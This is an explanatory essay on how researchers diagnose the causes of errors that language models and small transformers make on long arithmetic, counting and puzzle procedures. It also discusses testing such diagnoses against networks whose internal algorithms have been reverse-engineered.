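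Critics objected to the design of the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) cites a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern of moves continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. A grader would count this as a failure, although it is neither a slip nor a bug. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so failures on those versions can't be used to judge the models' reasoning.

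*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested whether running out of tokens could explain the failures. It repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. This is evidence against the token limit as the main cause, but the models may still have ended their answers early, since such answers would never reach the limit.

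Raju and Netrapalli kept the puzzle at 10 disks and varied how many of the first moves they asked for. The prompt supplied a rule for finding each move from its number in the sequence, so the models did not need to work out a solution. They also scrambled the disks' labels to prevent models from reciting a memorised answer. Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

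### A formula for accumulated error

Raju and Netrapalli attribute such failures to slightly wrong internal settings. At each step of an addition, for instance, the network should use only two digits and a carry. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, its output shifts slightly away from the correct token. The shift tends to grow with the length of the task, and the network writes a wrong token once it crosses a threshold.

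Their formula gives the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When *q* is a whole number, the accuracy is the probability that *q* random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution have a mean square below 1/(*rc*²).

The noise rate, *r*, determines how quickly errors build up. The other parameter, *q*, is the number of independent directions in which the output can go wrong, which Raju and Netrapalli interpret as roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

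*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The next table compares this with independent slips, with *r* set to 0.0001 and the slip rate chosen so that both accounts give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Independent slips | Accumulated error (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulated error has almost no effect on short tasks, because the model picks a single token at each step and a small shift does not change its choice. As tasks get longer, accuracy falls quickly, even though the noise rate stays the same and no step of the procedure is missing.

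Raju and Netrapalli report that the assumption that errors occur independently at each step fits their data poorly, although a formula based on that assumption had roughly described the carry errors in *AI-rithmetic*. They argue that errors at different steps are related because the same faulty settings affect the whole answer.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It matched most of the accuracy curves well. At a length of 1/√*r*, the fitted accuracy is about 60% for the tasks below, so the noise rates can be converted into lengths:

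| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 items | 66 items | 141 items |
| Tower of Hanoi, rule supplied | 62 moves | 34 moves | 115 moves |
| Adding binary numbers | 11 digits | 15 digits | 14 digits |
| Multiplying 7,869 by a longer number | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. When they prompted it to follow one digit-by-digit algorithm, without using the word "addition", the formula fit. This is evidence that the errors came from inconsistent procedures rather than simple noise, but they compared only accuracies and did not check whether the wrong answers matched any particular algorithm.

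Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated less, doing worse on short lists than the formula predicts. The meaning of *q* is also uncertain. In a task where each model repeatedly multiplied and added small numbers, the best-fitting value of *q* was 13.9 for Flash but 1.0 for Pro, though both had the same possible answers. Replacing *c*² with *c* fits the data about equally well overall, but Raju and Netrapalli preferred *c*² because it makes *q* easier to interpret.

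Even a perfect fit would not prove that the procedure is intact, because a bug that only certain problems trigger can also produce a smooth decline. If a model always mishandles one combination of digits that occurs in 1% of columns, it would get about 37% of random 100-column problems right, the same as a model that makes errors at random in 1% of columns. Repeating the same problems would distinguish the two, since the bug would cause the same errors each time.

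Raju and Netrapalli tried to reduce the errors by having Flash label each digit with its place. Flash did this by writing the number as a polynomial, in which the digit for 10³, for example, is the coefficient of *x*³. The length at which Flash's fitted accuracy was about 60% rose from 7 digits to 16. The model could evidently multiply much longer numbers when it had help keeping track of the digits. However, the new prompt also changed the order of the calculation, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

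### Following a procedure line by line

Panda and colleagues tested more directly whether models can follow a procedure spelled out in the prompt. Each problem gives two starting numbers and a list of steps, such as "S6 = S5 * S3", that combine earlier results. The benchmark has 55 datasets with 55,000 problems in total, and the procedures have 5 to 95 steps. The researchers tested 15 openly available models and examined the steps written by the ten that usually showed their work.

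| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 15 models | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error, 10 models | 89% | 28% |
| First errors that involve losing track of steps or values | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Failures with no readable answer | 28.8% | 43.1% |

A step counted as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier numbers, even if those numbers were wrong. Most first errors were arithmetic mistakes. In the others, the model typically used the wrong earlier number, swapped two numbers or skipped a step.

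A constant error rate could explain much of the decline in completed steps. A model with a 3.9% chance of error at every step would complete on average 89% of a 5-step procedure before its first error and 25% of a 95-step one, close to the observed 28%. This comparison is rough because the ten models differ greatly in accuracy. A mix of accurate and inaccurate models should complete more of a long procedure on average than a single model with their average error rate, so individual models may make more errors per step as procedures get longer.

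Even when every intermediate value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from about 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so larger numbers in the longer procedures do not explain the whole decline. Tracking errors made up a growing share of errors as procedures got longer. This suggests that models increasingly fail to track the current step, though longer procedures also contain more earlier values that a model could use by mistake.

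Magistral-Small completed 52% of the steps before its first error when the researchers allowed a deviation of 0.1%, but 85% when they allowed 1%. It seems to have often written approximate results where the task required exact ones. If it does this regularly, these errors are closer to the result of a faulty procedure than to random slips.

The missing answers fit neither explanation. The prompt may have contributed to them, since it required models to show all their steps but also to output only the final answer. Panda and colleagues ran each problem just once, always taking the most probable token, so their results cannot show which errors would recur under sampling.

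### Losing count

Counting has an even simpler procedure, which is to add one for each item. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan tested 126 versions of language models on longer and longer rows of identical items until the models could no longer count them. Each stage used 16 rows of slightly different lengths, so a model could not pass by repeating one plausible number.

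Once models passed their counting limit, their answers often jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. If the models were making independent slips while counting, their answers should drift gradually from the truth. For example, a model that missed one item in 100 would answer about 198 for a row of 200. About 5% of the responses did not contain a valid single number.

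Gemma 3 27B, an open model, correctly counted rows of up to 26 items. It failed at 27, then repeatedly answered 60 and, for longer rows, 100. Dai and Fan found a direction in its internal state that tracked the number of items up to the point of failure but not beyond. They had fitted this direction only to successful counts, so its failure to track longer rows is not conclusive. But when they replaced the internal states for a row of 10 items with states from rows of other lengths, the model's answer changed accordingly, so the model uses these states to count.

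Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and guess when these run out. This fits neither accumulated slips nor a stable procedural bug, because the procedure works up to a point and the model then stops using it.

The limit is less sharp than this description suggests, because their test allows an average error of up to 5% of the row's length. In their other counting study, the first error was nearly always an isolated slip that occurred before the limit. The same model can therefore show both slips and breakdowns, and only the size of the errors distinguishes them.

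Reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their counting limits were only slightly higher or even lower. Dai and Fan also had GPT-5.4 mini count while answering another question. Reasoning and coding questions disrupted its counting more than a second counting task did, so the errors did not depend only on the number of things to count.

### Slips and misunderstandings

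Zhang and Graf sorted errors by whether the model seemed to misunderstand the mathematics. Procedural errors are mistakes in copying, arithmetic or algebra without any sign of misunderstanding. Conceptual errors include misreading the problem or misapplying a principle. Impasse errors are steps where the model cannot continue, much like the impasses in repair theory. As in Panda and colleagues' test, a step could count as correct even if it used an earlier wrong result.

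Procedural errors were more common than conceptual ones. In the multiplication problems, the models often made mistakes at the end, when adding up the partial products. GPT-4o's score on these problems rose from 2 to 14 out of 30 when two models worked together and checked each other's reasoning. This suggests that many of the mistakes were slips that a second check could catch.

The study covers only 30 problems, and o1 did the labelling. An expert reviewed 70 steps and largely agreed with o1's labels (κ = 0.74), but saw those labels first, which may have increased the agreement. The categories also don't separate slips from bugs. If GPT-4o dropped the same carry every time, each case would count as a procedural error, just like a one-off mistake.

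Two larger collections of errors differ in how common calculation mistakes are. For *EngTrace* (2025), three experts read 137 wrong answers to engineering problems. Calculation mistakes were the largest category for all four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, though conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding the problem, and 135 of arithmetic and algebra.

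The kind of problem probably explains much of this difference. A long multiplication requires many calculations and leaves little to misunderstand. The problems in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* included figures and tables, which the models misread 69 times. The proportion of errors that are slips therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

An experimenter could test whether a mistake is a slip by deleting the first wrong line and everything after it, then having the model continue from that point 50 times. If the model wrote 7 × 9 = 56 by accident, it should usually write 63 on the new attempts. If it keeps writing 56, the experimenter could try other problems that require 7 × 9. A stable fault in that step should appear there too, while an error that occurs only after this particular text must depend on something earlier in the working.

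## Checking the method on networks whose algorithm is known

Investigators who diagnose a network from its errors usually cannot find out whether they are right. They can check their method on a *reverse-engineered network*, one for which researchers have worked out the internal computation on a task and tested their account by intervening on the network's parts. In a blind test, one person would diagnose the algorithm from the network's answers alone, and a second person who knows the algorithm would then compare the diagnosis with it.

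No published study appears to have checked this method on networks whose algorithm is known. One of the closest is *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023), which examined a network trained to imitate the Bellman–Ford algorithm. This algorithm finds the shortest route to every place on a map by repeatedly checking whether going through a neighbouring place would be shorter. The paper compared the network's answers with those of three faulty versions of the algorithm. One used only the length of the next road and ignored the distance already travelled, one scaled distances by a constant, and one added a little random noise.

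The network's answers were closest to those of the correct algorithm, and only the first faulty version was clearly different from the network. Nearly all of the wrong answers had been right at an earlier step, although the correct algorithm never changes a right answer. Comparing the candidate algorithms with one another is only part of a blind test, which also needs an independent answer key.

### Adding by rotation

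The best-known answer key comes from modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They found that it works in four steps:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 2π*ka*/113.
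2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers' angles to get the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles.

The network uses five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but these answers differ between circles, so only the right answer scores high on all five. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

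The trained network gets almost every sum right, so an analyst can learn very little from its errors but could learn more from its scores for wrong answers. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the next-highest scores would be about 2.6, for the two answers that are off by 16. Answers that are off by 1 would score about −2.0. An ordinary carrying procedure would not rank answers that are off by 16 above answers that are off by 1. This calculation is not in the paper, and the exact ranking depends on how the network weights its circles, but it shows how an analyst might diagnose an accurate network from its highest-scoring wrong answers.

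### Clock, Pizza and the gap between two numbers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it then finds the midpoint between the two being added. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

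This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines cross. The scores on a single circle are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is the angle that corresponds to adding 1. The Pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the gap between the numbers. The table shows the score of the correct answer for four sums on a 12-hour dial.

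| Sum | Gap | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Networks of both kinds can reach full accuracy, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. They can therefore be distinguished by their scores but not by which answers they get right. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same gap, as a fraction of how much it varied across all pairs. The result is near 0 if the gap determines the score and near 1 if the gap makes no difference. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

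They also made the networks fail by removing all but one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at certain gaps between the two input numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. The formula predicts the gaps at which the Pizza network should do worst. On the circle with a frequency of 17, the correct answer's score is almost zero when the numbers are 26 apart but about 0.80 when they are 25 apart. An analyst who sorted the errors by the size of the numbers or by their sum would probably miss this pattern.

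This is encouraging for diagnosis from outputs, but the test was not blind. Zhong and colleagues could see inside the networks, and they chose to look at the gap because the two formulas differ there.

### A disputed answer key

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem guarantees that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply than an exact remainder would, and the network outputs the candidate consistent with all the frequencies.

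Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock network that Zhong's group had published and found the same disc-shaped arrangement of midpoints as in a Pizza network. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

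The measurements by Zhong and colleagues are compatible with the two networks differing only in degree. A value of 0.85 means that the gap could explain up to 28% of the variation in the Clock network's scores, compared with up to 97% for a value of 0.17. The networks produce different outputs but may use the same algorithm. An analyst who diagnosed "Clock" in a blind test would be right according to one paper and wrong according to another, so the organisers would have to decide beforehand how detailed the answer key should be.

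### Predicting which carry chains fail

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, went from a known mechanism to its errors. They studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, reading and writing one digit at a time. According to their analysis, it combines three facts to find each digit of the answer:

- the last digit of the column's own sum
- whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither
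- whether the column after that produces a carry

The network's algorithm lets a carry cross one column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100, but not two, as in 445 + 555 = 1,000. Quirke and Barez found that the network did handle the first kind of problem well and the second badly.

That is good evidence for their account, and it shows that someone who knows the mechanism can predict which problems will be hard. But diagnosis requires inferring the mechanism from the errors, and someone who saw only the failures on long carry chains might propose a different mechanism with the same weakness.

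The later work from this group shows how easily that can happen. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe the one-layer network more simply, as using only the carry that each column produces by itself. The two descriptions predict different answers:

| Problem | Correct answer | 2023 description | Simpler description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 46 | 091 | 091 | 091 |
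| 45 + 55 | 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |

The later paper gives the only published wrong answer, 0901 for 555 + 446, which fits the simpler description but not the 2023 one. The overall error rate, however, is much closer to what the 2023 description predicts. In a test of a million questions, a one-layer network that reproduced the earlier results failed on 12,621, or about 1.3%. If the questions were random, the 2023 description predicts errors on 1.35% of them and the simpler one predicts errors on 17.4%. (Neither predicted rate is in the papers.) Running both descriptions on the million questions and comparing every digit with the network's answers would show whether either is correct.

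Quirke and colleagues then trained 45 more networks, nearly all with two or three layers, using extra examples of long chains. The accurate ones classify each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or uncertain because it sums to 9. They then use the columns further right to resolve the uncertain cases. Of all 46 networks, 29 failed on fewer than 10 questions in a million. One two-layer network for five-digit addition made no errors, so its answers could not show which correct method it used.

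### Circuits that explain only the right answers

The accepted description of a network's algorithm can also be incomplete. Researchers usually test a circuit by checking that it still works when they disable the rest of the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such circuits also reproduce the network's mistakes.

Their main example was GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a bone to". The right answer is "Ann", the name that appears only once. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Zhang and colleagues kept only a well-known published circuit of 26 attention heads (parts that move information between words) and set the other heads to their average activity. This reduced model made the same choice as the full model in 99.5% of the cases the full model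 had got right. It repeated only 15.2% of the full model's errors, usually choosing the right name instead.

Restoring some of the omitted parts raised the share of reproduced errors on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%, so someone studying only the right answers would have had little reason to include these parts. Some of them let the object in the sentence influence the choice of name. When the researchers replaced the information these parts took from the object with the information for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

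The same question applies to the bag-of-heuristics circuit for arithmetic, because Nikankin and colleagues tested its faithfulness only on problems the model had solved. An analyst might correctly identify the cause of an error and still fail to match an answer key based on such a circuit. Zhang and colleagues left addition out of their tests because the models made only seven errors on the public test set.

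Tests that remove one part at a time can also miss parts. Quirke and colleagues found groups of attention heads that back one another up in their networks that both add and subtract, so removing any one of these heads did little harm. When they kept only the parts in their first map of a six-digit network, the network retained most of its accuracy on addition but only about half or less on subtraction. Adding back about ten heads raised the subtraction figure to at least 94%.

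### Planting a known fault

Researchers who build the fault into a network don't have to discover it. One way to do this is with Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind released in 2023. It translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program's steps.

A subtraction bug that takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column would be easy to compile into a network. The compiler would use attention heads to implement an instruction that fetches the column's two digits, and neurons to implement one that looks up their difference, ignoring its sign. The network would answer 542 − 389 with 247, and its builders would know exactly why. The addition networks in *Don't Train It, Write It* already have a known fault of this sort, since they lose a carry after a limited number of columns.

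A compiled network may be too easy to diagnose, because it follows its program perfectly and has no competing strategies. Later benchmarks such as InterpBench (2024) address part of this problem by training transformers to follow the steps of a known program, so that their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. Researchers built both kinds of network to test methods that look inside networks, but both could also test diagnosis from errors.

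The other way is to train a network on answers that a faulty procedure produced. Its errors can then be as messy as those of any trained network, but the experimenter knows only which answers the network should give, not how it produces them. A network that learned the smaller-from-larger bug might look up the unsigned difference directly, or it might calculate both upper minus lower and lower minus upper and then choose one. Both mechanisms would make exactly the same errors. Quirke and colleagues found something similar to the second mechanism in their networks for addition and subtraction, which calculate both differences for each column and select one according to the sign of the answer.

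*Setting up for failure* (2025) shows that researchers can train a network to make an error and still not know what causes it. The researchers trained networks to reproduce a human memory error in which a person asked to recall one item reports another. They had to examine the networks' internal states to learn how the error arose. Most of the evidence suggested that the networks chose the wrong item after receiving the cue for which one to recall, rather than mixing up the items earlier.

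### Errors caused by damage

Experimenters can also create errors by damaging an accurate network, as Zhong and colleagues did when they removed circles. These errors can be easy to interpret. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer network for four-digit addition in which one attention head passes information from each column to the next. Without that head, the digits it affected were either right or off by one. When the researchers instead removed the final block of neurons, the network was wrong on every digit that needed a carry, and adding 1 to each of those digits corrected it.

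An analyst who saw the answers from the second damaged network would conclude that it adds without carrying. That is true of the damaged network but not of the original, which carries properly. Only someone who knows which part the experimenters removed can tell from the errors what that part contributed.

Damage can also change how the remaining parts behave. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing names, backup heads start copying names when researchers disable the main ones. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in the Clock network, its scores depended on the sum of the two numbers, a pattern its algorithm should not produce. They suspected that the final step was imperfect. An analyst could easily have mistaken this side effect for part of the original algorithm.

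Gentler interventions should carry less risk. An experimenter could change a carry signal slightly, as the researchers did with Qwen3-4B, or give the network longer numbers than it can handle reliably. Saved copies from earlier in training would also make errors, although the network may have used a different algorithm then.

### Inferring a misconception from a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues' library of misconceptions allows something close to a blind test, though the "student" is a program rather than a network. The library's faulty rules come from 67 sources on how people learn mathematics, and its 498 templates can generate more than a million problems.

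In the main test, a language model is given one of a student's wrong answers and has to predict the same student's answer to another problem. For example, a student evaluates √(*x*² + 25) at *x* = 8 and answers 13, because they took the square roots of *x*² and 25 separately and added them. The next problem is to find the straight-line distance to a point 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. A student who repeats the mistake would answer 11 instead of the correct distance, about 8.5.

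Chen and colleagues tested nine open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the wrong answer to a problem from the same template | 56.1% |
| The same, with the student's working shown | 64.6% |
| Predict the wrong answer to a problem from a different template | 40.5% |
| The same, with the student's working shown | 46.5% |
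| Apply a misconception described in words | 32.3% |

The models scored about 16 percentage points lower when the second problem looked different from the first, so some of their success came from copying a surface pattern. Showing the working helped eight of the nine models. The best result on different templates was 60.9%, from gpt-oss-120b with the working. Results by subject ranged from 82% for functions to 29% for coordinate geometry.

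These scores probably understate how well the models can diagnose errors. A model has to work out the faulty rule and then apply it, and the last row shows that the models had difficulty applying a rule even when it was stated. Chen and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to stick to a wrong method because they learn during training to give correct answers. A single wrong answer can also fit several rules, as 80 − 27 = 67 does, and the models could not ask for another example. A better test would let the model choose further problems and have it write the rule as a program, so that a computer could apply it.

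An experimenter could also train one network on each faulty rule in the library, mix in some slips, and give an analyst only the networks' answers. This would test whether the analyst can identify each rule, though not the mechanism that implements it.

### What a convincing blind test would contain

The organisers would need a varied set of networks, which could include compiled networks, networks trained on faulty answers, and small, normally trained networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. Short rules already predict most of the errors made by Charton's networks for common divisors and Collatz steps, so these would be good additions if somebody first worked out their internal computations. A few networks should make only random errors, and a few should use a procedure not on any list of known candidates. Otherwise an analyst could do well by always choosing the known bug that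 best matches the errors.

The set should also include pairs of networks that give the same answers by different mechanisms. The right diagnosis for these is that the answers are not enough to tell which mechanism a network uses. An analyst who confidently names one should lose marks even if the guess is correct.

Each answer key should describe the network at several levels, such as the rule its answers follow, the intermediate quantities it calculates and the parts that calculate them. A diagnosis from answers is most likely to identify the rule. Before the test, the organisers should check that each key reproduces the network's wrong answers, digit for digit. The two descriptions of the one-layer addition network show why this check matters.

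Analysts should be able to choose their own problems, up to a fixed number, because the most informative problems depend on which candidate algorithms are still plausible. Some analysts should see only the network's final answers, while others also see its scores for every possible answer. Comparing the two groups would show how much the scores help, especially with networks as accurate as the Clock and Pizza ones.

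The analysts would then submit each diagnosis as a runnable algorithm before seeing the final test problems. The organisers could score each diagnosis by the probability it gives to the network's exact answers, compared with rival candidates and with a model of random slips. They would separately compare it with the network's known algorithm, because a wrong diagnosis can still predict well.

A fairly small test could show that the method works better than guessing. Suppose the analyst has to assign each of 40 networks to one of four equally likely families of algorithm. Someone who guessed would get about 10 right, and would get 20 or more right less than once in 1,000 tries. To show that the method also works on language models, the organisers would need at least some networks that learned from ordinary text and have several ways of doing the same sum.
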